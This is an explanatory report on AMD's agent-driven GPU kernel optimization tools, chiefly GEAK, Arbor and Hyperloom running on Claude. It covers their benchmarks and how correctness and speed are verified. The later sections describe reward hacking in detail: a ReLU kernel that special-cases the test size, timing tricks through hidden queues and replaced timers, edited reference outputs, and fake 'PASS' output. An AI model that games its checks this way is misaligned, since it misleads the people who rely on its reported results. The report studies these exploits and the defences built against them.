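Anthropic has not published a log of Claude's weekend of work on the MI355X, but AMD has released several tools in which an agent does similar work, along with their code and test results. Most of these tools have run on Claude. In all of them, the agent repeats the same loop. It finds where a program spends its time, rewrites a slow part, checks that the output is still right, and keeps the change only if the program became faster.

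### One pass through the loop

AMD's main tool for this work is GEAK, short for Generating Efficient AI-Centric Kernels. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes how the latest version tuned vLLM to run MiniMax M3 on eight MI355X GPUs. The test server handled 64 requests at a time, each with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

GEAK begins by profiling. It starts the server, lets it warm up, sends it the test traffic and records how long each kernel runs. For MiniMax M3, the bottleneck was sparse attention, in which the model divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, scores each block and computes attention only over the highest-scoring ones. This saves work on long prompts.

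Rewriting a kernel takes a lot of work, so GEAK first tries different server settings and other ready-made kernels. If a kernel still looks worth rewriting, GEAK copies it into a separate task, along with real inputs from the server and their correct outputs. Agents can then test new versions without restarting the whole model each time.

The agent then proposes changes, such as the two GEAK made to MiniMax M3's attention code. During prefill, the old kernel loaded each block of 128 tokens whole, which was a poor fit for the matrix units and on-chip memory of AMD's GPUs. The new kernel splits the block into smaller pieces and carries its running totals from one piece to the next. During decode, the old kernel often used the matrix units to multiply a table by a single column. Those units work on many columns at once, so most of their capacity went unused. GEAK added a shortcut that multiplies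 and adds the numbers directly, and kept the old code for wider tables.

If the new kernel doesn't compile, the agent reads the error and tries again. If it compiles, GEAK compares its output with the saved output. The two rarely match to the last digit, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so the test needs a tolerance. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about AMD's benchmark for coding agents, describes a typical test. The kernel rescales rows of numbers and must work on five table sizes, from 32 by 128 to 512 by 4,096. Each result may differ from the reference by up to 0.01 plus 1 percent of the reference value, so if the right answer is 2, anything from 1.97 to 2.03 passes. The test then does 10 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs.

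After one GEAK agent writes a kernel, another agent applies the change to a clean copy of the code and times it again. If this second test confirms the gain, GEAK puts the kernel into the live server and measures the whole workload. MiniMax M3's output rose 42.2 percent, from 1,184 to 1,683 tokens a second. The median wait for the first token fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.9, and the model's score on a set of school maths problems stayed about the same. If a change fails the whole-workload test, GEAK removes it. If it passes, another kernel may now be the slowest, so GEAK profiles the server again and repeats the process.

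### What a faster kernel is worth

Amdahl's law gives the end-to-end speedup from improving one part of a program:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the run time that the part takes, and s is how many times faster the part becomes. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds and one kernel accounts for 30 of them. If an agent makes that kernel twice as fast, the job takes 85 seconds, a speedup of about 18 percent. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the other 70 seconds would remain, so the largest possible speedup from improving it is about 43 percent.

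The law can also be used to work back from the overall gain to the parts that were rewritten. After a 42.2 percent gain, MiniMax M3's server needs 70.3 percent of its earlier time to produce the same output, so the parts GEAK rewrote must have taken at least 29.7 percent of the original run time. If they took 40 percent, they became about 3.9 times as fast, and if they took 60 percent, about twice as fast. AMD did not publish the share, so readers can't calculate from the overall gain how much faster GEAK made those parts.

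A very large gain implies a poor starting point. AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* reports that a new attention kernel made DeepSeek V4 run 2.1 times as fast end to end on the MI355, with 8,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers and 32 simultaneous requests. By Amdahl's law, that operation must have taken more than half of the original run time. GEAK's work included moving it from PyTorch to Triton, so experts probably had not already tuned the earlier version. Gains on mature code are smaller. AMD's *GEAK V3* reports that a better attention kernel made AMD's GPT-OSS 120B entry in MLPerf, an industry speed contest, 8 to 10 percent faster.

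GEAK v4 uses a simplified version of the law to decide what to work on. It multiplies each kernel's share of GPU time by the speedup it expects. AMD's example is that making a kernel five times as fast helps little if it takes 2 percent of the time, while a 15 percent improvement to the main matrix multiplication helps a lot. That ranking is right, but the formula, as AMD gives it, too strongly favours kernels that take a large share of the time. A kernel that takes 60 percent of the time and can become 1.05 times as fast scores 0.63, but speeding it up would save only 3 percent of the run time. One that takes 20 percent and can become twice as fast would save 10 percent, yet it scores only 0.40. Measuring the whole server would reveal this, but only after GEAK had worked for hours on the wrong kernel.

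Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the program stays the same, and in a serving engine it often doesn't. *Arbor* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD's experience with another optimization tool. In one case, a kernel took 13.5 percent of the time, and an agent made it 1.26 times as fast. The law predicts a gain of 2.9 percent, but the server gained 1.5 percent. Because decoding had become faster, the engine's scheduler put fewer requests in each batch, which made the other operations less efficient.

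Another rewritten kernel was twice as fast on its own but reduced the server's throughput by 38 percent. It skipped columns that the model didn't need and produced identical results, but the next kernel was written for the wider table and fell back on slow code. A single long request then slowed every other request in the batch. Testing the kernel alone would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only with a realistic mix of long and short requests.

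### What GEAK leaves to Claude

GEAK v4 runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AMD's *What is GEAK?* (2026) explains that an ordinary JavaScript program controls the order of the steps, the time budget, the tests and when to stop. Claude does the parts that need judgment, such as interpreting the profile, choosing a strategy and writing the kernel. This division makes runs easier to repeat and prevents an agent from skipping a test it judges unnecessary.

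Several copies of Claude work on each kernel under different instructions. A "TechLead" chooses two or three directions for each round. "Engineers" then work on them in separate copies of the code. One might change the algorithm while another changes how the kernel reads memory. An "Integrator" tries to combine the changes that passed and keeps the combination only if it beats the best single change.

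AMD's *Run a GEAK workflow* (2026) shows that the user only needs to write one sentence naming the model, the serving engine and the GPUs. The default time budget is five hours in fast mode and 24 in deep mode. Claude Code normally asks permission before running commands, but AMD's instructions turn this off because otherwise someone would have to approve every build and benchmark. AMD takes a more cautious approach in a profiling tutorial, where Claude Opus 4.7 tunes a kernel through the Cursor editor while a developer reviews each important step.

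GEAK also gives the agents reference material on AMD's hardware, including recipes that AMD's engineers wrote. The agents may get ideas from this material, but every idea has to pass the same tests. In one case, GEAK v3 optimized a kernel for 4-bit numbers that had to round values down to a power of two. The original kernel did this by calculating a logarithm and then an exponential. But a computer already stores a number such as 20 as 1.25 × 2⁴, with the 4 in its own group of bits. The agent's version reads those bits directly and skips both calculations. Together with two other changes, this made the kernel 1.95 times as fast across 55 test configurations.

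AMD has extended GEAK quickly. *GEAK* (2025) introduced the first version, which wrote single Triton kernels from a short instruction, tested them and used the errors to revise them. At its best, it produced correct code for 55 percent of the tasks in one test set. The second version added feedback from a profiler, the third could work across the files of a whole codebase, and the fourth can tune an entire serving engine.

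In AMD's tests of version 4, which used Claude Opus 4.8, Triton kernels became 2.21 times as fast on average, compared with 1.64 times for version 3.2. AMD credits the new workflow, not just a larger model, but doesn't say which model it used with version 3.2 in this comparison, so a better Claude model may have contributed. Results from different posts are also hard to compare. AMD had earlier reported 2.22 times for version 3, but it tested other kernels on a newer GPU.

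A better test of the workflow is to compare it with Claude Code alone. On kernels that dominate real inference and that engineers had already tuned, Claude Code averaged a speedup of 1.09 times and GEAK v4 averaged 1.33 times. However, the post doesn't give the time allowed for Claude Code alone. GEAK's speedup rose from 1.30 times after 47 minutes to 1.51 times after 104 minutes, so some of its advantage may come from working longer.

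### Choosing what to try next

AMD's *Hyperloom* describes the system that directs the whole search. The user describes a workload, and Hyperloom passes it between several tools. Magpie runs the benchmark, checks the kernels and records a trace, which is a timeline of everything the GPU did. TraceLens reads the trace, estimates how close each kernel is to the hardware's limits, and lists the best opportunities for improvement. GEAK then rewrites kernels while Arbor, the tool that Prakriya and colleagues describe, searches for improvements to the whole serving stack. According to AMD's *Hyperloom optimization loop* (2026), the system can repeat the cycle as long as time remains and something is worth improving.

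AMD says Hyperloom reduces the work from weeks to hours, though the announcement includes no measured comparison with human engineers. The search is clearly a large part of the job. A full benchmark of a serving engine can take an hour, so an agent can test only a few of the possible changes in a day and has to choose them well.

Prakriya and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools, notes and tests in every run and changed only who chose the next target. Claude had 12 hours to speed up DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four MI355X GPUs. The traffic came from recordings of 393 real Claude Code sessions. They repeated each method four times.

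| Who chose the next target | Average gain in 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Claude | 14.0% |
| Program that finished one category before starting the next | 26.4% |
| Program that re-ranked the categories after every result | 30.1% |
| Program that gave several agents separate targets at once | 33.4% |

When Claude chose its own targets, it tended to switch as soon as one became difficult. In one transcript, it wrote "I'm going around in circles" and switched from a memory problem to an unrelated scheduling change. Its gains ranged from 6.6 to 19.1 percent. All four of its runs eventually reached 30 percent, but took 16 to 30 hours. The parallel agents got the best result but used about three times as many tokens.

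The re-ranking program scored each category of change with a formula that statisticians developed for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts:

score = v × r + 1.41 × √(ln N / n)

The first term multiplies the estimated value of the category, v, by the share of attempts that have succeeded so far, r, which starts at one half. The second is a bonus for categories with few attempts, where N is the total number of attempts and n the number in this category. Without the bonus, a category worth 30 percent scores lower than an untried one worth 10 percent once fewer than one in six attempts has succeeded. In one run, Claude moved away from sparse attention, the most promising category at the start, after attempts at it failed. It then merged several small operations into one kernel, which removed 80 kernel launches from each pass through the model and brought a gain of 19.4 percent.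 The researchers recalculated the choices with no bonus and with a doubled one, and the same category scored highest each time, so the benefit came from giving up on failures at the right moment.

What Claude finds still depends heavily on chance. In two runs, it had to fix the same bug in the handling of 8-bit numbers. In one, it also fixed a related problem it noticed, for a gain of 18.6 percent, while in the other it fixed only the bug and gained 0.9 percent. Both runs still ended with gains close to 30 percent, because Claude found improvements elsewhere in the second.

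Arbor improved the performance of six language models on the MI355X by 40 to 193 percent over AMD's own optimized settings for InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmark. Each figure is the best of several attempts, so a typical run would gain less. The largest gain was on the Chinese model GLM-5. TensorWave's *AMD's Agentic Optimization Loop*, a report on a talk by Prakriya, attributes much of that gain to the lack of tuned configurations in AMD's library for many of the matrix sizes that GLM-5 uses. The agent tuned 55 matrix-multiplication kernels and added a new one for converting numbers to eight bits. This kind of tuning requires more patience than invention, but missing configurations also caused some of AMD's earlier slowdowns, and an agent can check for them on every new model.

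### Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GEAK on the same tasks

AgentKernelArena lets AMD compare agents fairly by giving each one the same prompt and an hour for each task, then measuring the result with a separate program. The paper on the benchmark (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) covers 196 tasks on the MI300X, with three attempts at each. The agents had to speed up existing HIP or Triton kernels, or write HIP kernels from a PyTorch description.

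The table gives geometric means, which a few extreme results distort less than they distort ordinary averages. If one kernel becomes 16 times as fast and two others stay the same, the ordinary average speedup is 6 times, while the geometric mean is about 2.5 times.

| Agent and model | Improving HIP | Improving Triton | PyTorch to HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 3.31× | 1.30× | 4.53× |
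| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 2.97× | 1.31× | 4.64× |
| Cursor, Opus 4.6 | 2.42× | 1.18× | 4.49× |
| Cursor, GPT-5.4 | 2.67× | 1.10× | 2.19× |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.28× | 1.06× | 3.79× |

Claude models did best in all three categories, but the program the model runs in also affects the results. Opus 4.6 sped up HIP kernels by a factor of 3.31 in Claude Code and 2.42 in Cursor. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

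The results also depend heavily on the code the agents start from. PyTorch is the easiest baseline to beat, because its standard mode runs operations one at a time and is rather slow. The agents gained least on the Triton kernels, because most came from vLLM, where engineers had already tuned many of them, and because the Triton compiler leaves less to improve by hand.

Almost all the kernels gave correct results on the table sizes that the agents could see. When Younesian and colleagues tried other sizes, the improved HIP and Triton kernels mostly kept working, but many of the kernels written from scratch failed because the agents had hard-coded the sizes they could see. Such kernels may be acceptable for a company that serves one model with fixed dimensions, but a general library such as AITER can't use them.

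The July 2026 blog post adds GEAK v3 to the comparison, on 44 tasks. With the same model, Opus 4.6, GEAK made HIP kernels 9.04 times as fast on average and Claude Code made them 6.08 times as fast, but the medians were 3.03 and 3.05. GEAK's additional machinery therefore made no difference on a typical HIP kernel, and its higher average came from a few very large gains. It helped more consistently with Triton, where the median speedup was 1.31 times for GEAK and 1.04 times for Claude Code.

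Four of the tasks came closest to what AMD's engineers do. The agents had to improve kernels inside rocPRIM, a mature AMD library of basic operations such as sorting, without breaking the rest of the code. GEAK v3 achieved an average speedup of 1.20 times and Claude Code 1.15 times. Four tasks are too few to rank the two agents. For well-maintained code, gains of 15 to 20 percent are a more realistic expectation than the ninefold average on the HIP tasks.

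### AMD Skills and ROCm.AI

An agent that has seen far more CUDA than ROCm code may give a user the wrong command or assume the wrong thread-group size. AMD Skills are meant to prevent this. According to StorageReview, they contain AMD's own instructions and tested procedures for installing, migrating, debugging and optimizing software, and work in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agent reads the relevant instructions when it needs them, so AMD doesn't have to retrain the model. AMD's Vamsi Boppana said the aim is to turn popular coding agents into "Rocm superusers", according to ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai*.

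The Skills are part of ROCm.AI, which also includes Hyperloom and a command-line tool for installing and running models. AMD made ROCm.AI generally available with ROCm 10. AMD gives no figures for how much the Skills improve an agent's performance.

AMD does advertise an average 3.3-fold improvement in inference over ROCm 7 on the same hardware, which it attributes to AI-driven optimization. According to a footnote, AMD ran GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on eight MI355X GPUs on 7 July 2026, once with ROCm 7.0 and once with a preview of ROCm.AI, based on ROCm 7.2.2. The footnote doesn't give the prompt lengths, the number of simultaneous users or the result for each model.

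The serving software changed between the two runs, along with ROCm. Kimi-K2.5 moved from vLLM 0.16 to 0.22, and GLM-5 moved from SGLang to ATOM, AMD's own serving engine. For DeepSeek-R1, the older software package is dated September 2025 and the newer one June 2026. The 3.3 figure therefore includes up to nine months of work by everyone who contributes to these engines, most of whom don't work for AMD. It fairly measures how much a customer gains by updating everything, but it doesn't isolate what AI agents contributed.

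Agents may still account for much of the improvement. Arbor alone made GLM-5 2.9 times as fast on the same type of GPU, although in a different serving engine. AMD could measure the agents' contribution by running the new software with and without their changes, but it has not published such a test. The figure for training, a 2.4-fold improvement, has the same weakness.

### Which tools need Claude

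| Tool | Role | Model | Relation to the agreement of 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAK v3 | Tunes kernels in a codebase | AMD tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 | Earlier |
| GEAK v4 | Tunes kernels and whole servers | Requires Claude Code | AMD tested it on 8 July |
| Arbor | Searches for improvements | Claude Opus 4.6 in the published comparison | First results by April |
| AgentKernelArena | Compares agents | Any | Paper from May |
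| Hyperloom | Directs the other tools | Starts from Claude Code, Cursor or Codex | Preview in July, version 1.0 in August |
| AMD Skills | Supply AMD's expertise | Claude, Cursor or Codex | Announced a day later |

Hyperloom can use Claude to write GPU kernels even when a developer starts it from another supported agent, such as OpenAI's Codex. AMD's *GEAK* page explains that Hyperloom hands kernel work to GEAK by default when it runs directly on a machine, and GEAK v4 needs Claude Code. AMD's *Install GEAK* tells users to get a key for Anthropic's paid service, so outside developers who tune AMD GPUs this way become Anthropic's customers.

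AMD may not want to depend on one supplier's model forever. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper from September, covers large datasets for training agents to optimize AMD kernels. Training on such datasets could eventually make smaller or open models good enough for some of this work. For now, AMD's most capable kernel tool, GEAK v4, runs on Claude. AMD's instructions for it already listed Claude Code as a requirement on 17 July, five days before the two companies announced their collaboration.

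## How can anyone tell that AI-written GPU code is correct and faster?

Every speedup that AMD's agents report depends on a test of correctness and a test of speed. Both tests are harder to get right than they look, and an agent that tries hundreds of changes may find one that passes even though the code is wrong or no faster.

### Why correct kernels disagree

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU keeps more digits, but a kernel may add a million numbers, and a faster kernel often adds them in a different order, so its result can differ from the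 original kernel's even when neither has a bug.

A correctness test therefore has to allow some difference. The AgentKernelArena test described earlier allows 0.01 plus 1 percent of the reference value. Suppose the old kernel is the reference and gives 100, while the new one gives 101. The new kernel passes because the difference of 1 is just under the limit of 1.01. It would fail if the limit were below 1, even though its answer is closer than the old kernel's to the exact sum of 100.8.

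Suppose another kernel has to average 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 but leaves the last 20 out of the sum. The right answer is about 0.500, and the kernel returns about 0.490. Each limit in the table is the stated percentage of the reference value plus the same percentage of 1.

| Kernel | Reference | New result | Limit at 1% | Limit at 0.8% | Limit at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, adds in another order | 100 | 101 | 1.01: passes | 0.808: fails | 0.101: fails |
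| Wrong, skips 20 numbers | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.015: passes | 0.012: passes | 0.0015: fails |

No limit of this kind accepts the right kernel and rejects the wrong one. At 0.8 percent, the test gets both backwards.

Real kernels show the same trade-off. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models rewrite PyTorch programs as kernels for an Nvidia GPU. When they tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate on the simplest tasks fell from 95 to 71 percent. They attribute the drop mainly to rounding, since adding a million 32-bit numbers in a different order can cause an error of about 0.0001. The stricter test also raised GPT-5.5's average speedup on those tasks from 0.90 to 1.25 times, even though its kernels had not improved, because the kernels it removed from the average were mostly slow.

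One remedy is to measure how much correct results vary. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a set of 235 kernel tasks, bases its limits on repeated runs of many of the reference programs with random inputs. Each task's limit is 25 percent above the tolerance those runs needed. This works better than using one limit for every kernel, but it doesn't prove that a kernel within the limit is correct. AMD's tools also rely on tests rather than formal proofs that two kernels are equivalent.

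### Inputs that the tests leave out

ReLU, a common operation in AI models, replaces every negative number with zero. KernelBench, a widely used test set from early 2025, tested ReLU on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that checked for the size of the test table and returned the numbers unchanged. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task.

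Another group had already reported this weakness in 2025, estimating that KernelBench overstated correctness on its simplest tasks by 31 percent. Zhang and colleagues added three sets of inputs, multiplying the original numbers by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the negative numbers exposed the most failures. Testing other table sizes would not have exposed the ReLU kernel, because it ran correct code for every size except the expected one.

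Testing at other sizes exposes a different fault. When Younesian and colleagues tried awkward dimensions such as 37, 131 and 4,003 on AMD GPUs, only 60 to 90 percent of the HIP kernels written from scratch still worked, depending on the agent. A thorough test has to vary both the input values and the sizes.

Random test data can also hide a mistake. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks required a kernel to compare a table of about a billion predictions with a list of targets and return a single average. The version by the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to the table's rows instead of its columns. With random data the average was almost the same, so the kernel passed every test, and it ran at 8.3 times the original speed. The researchers count it as a hack, though an honest mistake would look the same.

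The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to read the code of 453 kernels that had passed the improved tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers confirmed four of these as hacks. Claude alone flagged eight more, which used incorrect algebra but produced errors small enough to stay within the tests' tolerance. At least 12 of the 453 kernels, or nearly 3 percent, were therefore wrong.

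Some faulty kernels give a different wrong answer each time they run. On ROCm 6.4, for example, a kernel could request more on-chip memory than the GPU had and read whatever lay past the end of that memory. ROCm 7 blocks such requests when the kernel starts. The startup Wafer now runs each kernel repeatedly and rejects it if a single bit of the output differs. This test can also reject correct kernels. One 4-bit kernel that AMD sped up with GEAK v3 adds partial sums to the output in whatever order they finish, so its last digits may change from run to run.

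### Timing a kernel

GPUs change their clock speed with temperature and power, and data left in a cache makes the next run faster. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore fixes the clock speed, overwrites 256 megabytes of memory before each run to empty the cache, and averages three rounds of 50 runs.

Any remaining noise matters more when an agent tries many versions and keeps the fastest. Suppose timings vary by about 3 percent (one standard deviation) and an agent submits 20 changes that make no difference. The best of them will appear about 5.6 percent faster on average. AMD's *Apex*, a tool for training and testing kernel-writing agents, installs a kernel if it measures more than 5 percent faster, so it could install that change. GEAK v4's second measurement in a clean workspace removes most of this error, since a lucky timing is unlikely to repeat. Apex also benchmarks the whole model at the end.

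An agent can also make code seem faster by moving work where the timer doesn't measure it. The main program puts each GPU job in a queue and continues without waiting for it to finish. A simple timer measures only the default queue. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes kernels that move their work to a second queue, so the timer records little more than the time to start the job. The GPU finishes before the correctness test reads the output, so the answer is still right. To counter this, the benchmark runs the kernel inside the full serving framework and keeps the timing and accuracy programs in separate processes, where the kernel can't alter them.

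*SOL-ExecBench* describes agents saving the answer from the correctness test to return it during the timed runs, and replacing the timing function with their own. The benchmark now moves the inputs to a new memory address for every run and checks that the timing function hasn't been replaced. In another case, a kernel did its calculation once while the software was recording GPU commands, but the recording came out empty, so every replay took almost no time. The agent may have planned this, but the cause was a missing setting that a human programmer could also have forgotten.

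#### Faster than what?

Much of the exaggeration in reported speedups comes from slow baselines rather than cheating. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual KernelBench rules and 0.88 times under the rules of Zhang and colleagues. Most of that drop came from switching on a standard PyTorch option that speeds up matrix multiplication on Nvidia GPUs. At the middle difficulty level, this option alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra correctness tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

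The models couldn't compile, test and revise their code, which is how GEAK and Claude Code get most of their gains, so those results don't show that agents can't write fast kernels. Even with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the middle level.

#### The hardware's speed limit

A calculation from the chip's specifications can expose some false speedups without any knowledge of the trick. *SOL-ExecBench* uses this lower bound on a kernel's run time:

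shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

For example, a ReLU kernel that reads 4 gigabytes and writes 4 gigabytes on a GPU with 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth needs at least a millisecond. If the measured time is a tenth of that, the kernel has skipped work or made the timer give a false reading. The benchmark's developers treat such a result as a reason to inspect the code, not as proof of cheating, because a kernel can sometimes skip work correctly when the data has a special structure. The limit also can't catch a false speedup when the original code was so slow that the claimed time is still possible on the hardware.

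AMD could apply this check to its own figures. The Apex project page lists seven kernels as validated. Four did not get faster, two got 5 and 14 percent faster, and the seventh, which adds up numbers held on several GPUs, became 36 times as fast. AMD doesn't explain the 36-fold speedup. The original version may have been very slow, and comparing the new time with the speed of the links between the GPUs would show whether it is possible.

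### What AMD's tool builders ran into

Shan and colleagues read AMD's public code and concluded that "generating a kernel is the easy part, trusting the number is not". An earlier version of GEAK sometimes scored the original kernel instead of the agent's patch, without any warning, because of a bug in AMD's tool and not a trick by an agent. Since the test ran unchanged code, a broken patch could pass and a good patch would show no gain. GEAK v4 requires evidence that the new kernel ran in the server.

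Other guards are meant to stop agents from cheating. An agent that can edit the test files can make a wrong kernel pass by rewriting the reference answer, so GEAK has a mode that discards such edits. Apex analyzes the structure of each program and penalizes code that prints "PASS" without running the test, exits early or reports false timings. It also bans certain libraries, to stop an agent from calling a kernel that AMD had already tuned instead of optimizing the Triton kernel it was given. AMD has not published how often its agents tried any of this.

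The ban on libraries makes sense for training, which aims to teach a model to write kernels. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports similar behaviour during training, when the model called the standard operation, wrote a kernel and never used it, or ran one and ignored its result. The researchers catch these cases with a program that traces which code can run and a second language model as judge. But a customer has no reason to object to a faster library. GEAK v4 raised one Qwen model's output by 60 percent after replacing a Triton kernel with one from AMD's Composable Kernel library.

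GEAK v4 has the strictest rules of AMD's tools. It doesn't let agents change the saved reference outputs or see the code's history. Agents compile in separate caches and take turns on the GPU, so one agent's work doesn't slow another's test. The final comparison on the live server also checks that the outputs still match.

The tests can still be incomplete. When a kernel has no tests, GEAK v3 generates them and locks them before optimization begins, so an agent can't weaken them later. But any case those tests miss stays untested for the whole run. GEAK v3 avoids much of this problem when it only chooses among AMD's ready-made matrix kernels, which AMD treats as numerically equivalent.

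The best evidence that defences against cheating work comes from three public competitions to speed up AMD kernels, which people entered with and without coding agents. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that 3.45 percent of 141,800 submissions were hacks before they installed their defences, and 0.37 percent of 40,998 were afterwards. Their system combines fixed rules, hardware limits and a language model that looks for new tricks. When the model flags one with high confidence, the organizers add a fixed rule against it. The figures can't include hacks that nobody noticed, but a ninefold fall within 32 days is a large effect for fairly simple defences.

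AMD's *Hyperloom documentation* (2026) promises that the system will check both performance and correctness without manual intervention. Younesian and colleagues are more cautious in the AgentKernelArena post, and tell users to validate generated kernels themselves before deploying them. For *SOL-ExecBench*, a person reviews every kernel considered as a new baseline. AMD would do well to require the same review for code that goes into ROCm.

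### A fluent model with a score of zero

A faulty kernel in AMD's AITER software made the DeepSeek-R1 model give wrong answers, though it still wrote fluent text. The model scored zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized sub-networks and then adds up their outputs. AITER's 4-bit kernel for this step did not clear the memory in which it built the sum, so leftover numbers got into the result. Shan and colleagues report that AMD patched the kernel in June 2026.

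A smaller failure was still unresolved in late July. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80 percent on GSM8K with 64 simultaneous requests, but about 94 percent at every other load SemiAnalysis tested. AMD attributed the drop to rare rounding problems in its number-conversion kernels that occur only at that batch size, and declined to prioritize a fix. An operator who tested the model only with 32 or 128 simultaneous requests would have missed the problem.

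SemiAnalysis gives no indication that an AI wrote the faulty code, but an agent's kernel could fail in the same way, and a speed test would not reveal either failure. Accuracy tests that would block a faulty change to AITER were still only planned when Shan and colleagues wrote.

A maths test easily detects failures this large, but not small ones. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so two runs of a model that gets about 94 percent of them right can differ by almost 2 points by chance. Detecting a half-point loss with the same confidence would take around 17,000 questions. AMD found no significant change in MiniMax M3's GSM8K score after GEAK v4 rewrote its attention code. That result rules out a failure like the one with DeepSeek-R1, but the new kernels could still make a few answers in a thousand worse.

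### How often do current models cheat?

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, agents cheated in a much larger share of runs with some models than with others.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
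| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

An agent writing GPU kernels can also get credit for a task without doing it. But each rate covers all 25 scenarios together, so it can't be applied directly to GPU code. Kernel tasks also have unusual loopholes, such as hidden queues and loose tolerances, and unusually strong defences, such as hardware limits. AMD's published GEAK v4 tests used Claude Opus 4.8, which is not in the table.

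Kernel work also gives an agent many chances to cheat. If an agent cheated in 4.1 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, a search with 50 attempts would have an 88 percent chance of at least one cheat. At 0.8 percent, the chance would still be 33 percent. A false speedup is often larger than a real one, so a search that keeps the fastest version will tend to select the cheat. More honest models reduce the risk, but a long search needs good tests whichever model it uses.

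### Does easy checking make GPU code a good job for agents?

There is a strong argument that AI-written GPU code can be checked automatically. An agent optimizing a kernel can compare the new version's output with the old kernel's on any input, whereas for most software a person has to decide what the correct behaviour is. The agent can run thousands of these comparisons on random inputs in minutes, and it can measure speed as a single number. It can therefore learn from each attempt without waiting for a person, which is a large part of why GEAK and Arbor work.

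The counterargument is that agents optimize for whatever the test measures, so they exploit any gap between the test and the real goal. The ReLU kernel is an extreme example. An automatic search would rank it first, even though a person who wrote it would know it was useless.

The argument for agents is stronger for speed than for correctness. A company that serves a model cares about the output of the whole server, which it can measure on its own traffic. Exploiting a flaw in a small timing test would not raise that output. Correctness is harder to check because faults can depend on the combination of model, number format, load and division of work among GPUs. Ten models, three formats, seven levels of load and four ways of dividing the work make 840 combinations. An agent may produce a new kernel in an afternoon, but one server would need 35 days to test it on every combination at an hour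 each.

Even an honest agent can tune code too narrowly to a benchmark. Hyperloom takes its performance target from InferenceX. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which runs InferenceX, welcome this because improvements to open-source software help everyone. But InferenceX's standard tests use random prompts of about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. In three months of SemiAnalysis's own coding-agent traffic, the median prompt was 140,000 tokens and the median answer was 396. A gain on the standard tests may be much smaller on that kind of work, so SemiAnalysis has added AgentX, a benchmark that replays the recorded traffic.

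## How does AMD use Claude in its own engineering, and what holds it back?

Some AMD engineers had already been using coding agents for months when the company agreed in July 2026 to adopt Claude across its engineering and product teams. The fullest official account of their work is *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* (2026), a 13 August post by AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster. He writes that AMD uses agents in software, firmware (the low-level code built into a device) and parts of chip design. AMD wants agents to help make its engineers ten times as productive "over time".

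### What the agents do

Papermaster's one example of a result is an agent workflow that solved a chip-design problem in a day after people had investigated it for weeks. He doesn't identify the problem or the model. The earlier investigation probably helped, since engineers would have ruled out some causes before the agent started.

In AMD's April 2026 post *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design*, Alex Starr, who leads an applied AI team at the company, describes more routine work. Before AMD manufactures a chip, it runs millions of simulations of the design, which can turn up thousands of failures. Engineers used to sort many of these by hand. Agents now help group similar failures and decide which are most urgent, so if 300 failures have the same cause, engineers can investigate them once. AI also helps with timing closure, which means adjusting a circuit until every signal arrives within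 the time the chip's clock allows. Starr gives no figures for the time saved.

Anush Elangovan, the vice president in charge of AMD's AI software, gave the most detailed account of agents in the company's software work in *250,000 Lines of Code/Week* (Bronsdon, 2026), an April interview for the podcast Chain of Thought. He was running 10 to 12 agents at once on three machines, and they used 6.5 billion tokens a week. With Claude Code, he had produced an open-source Windows driver for AMD GPUs without opening a text editor. He said a rewrite of the driver would once have needed six people, six months and $2 million of hardware.

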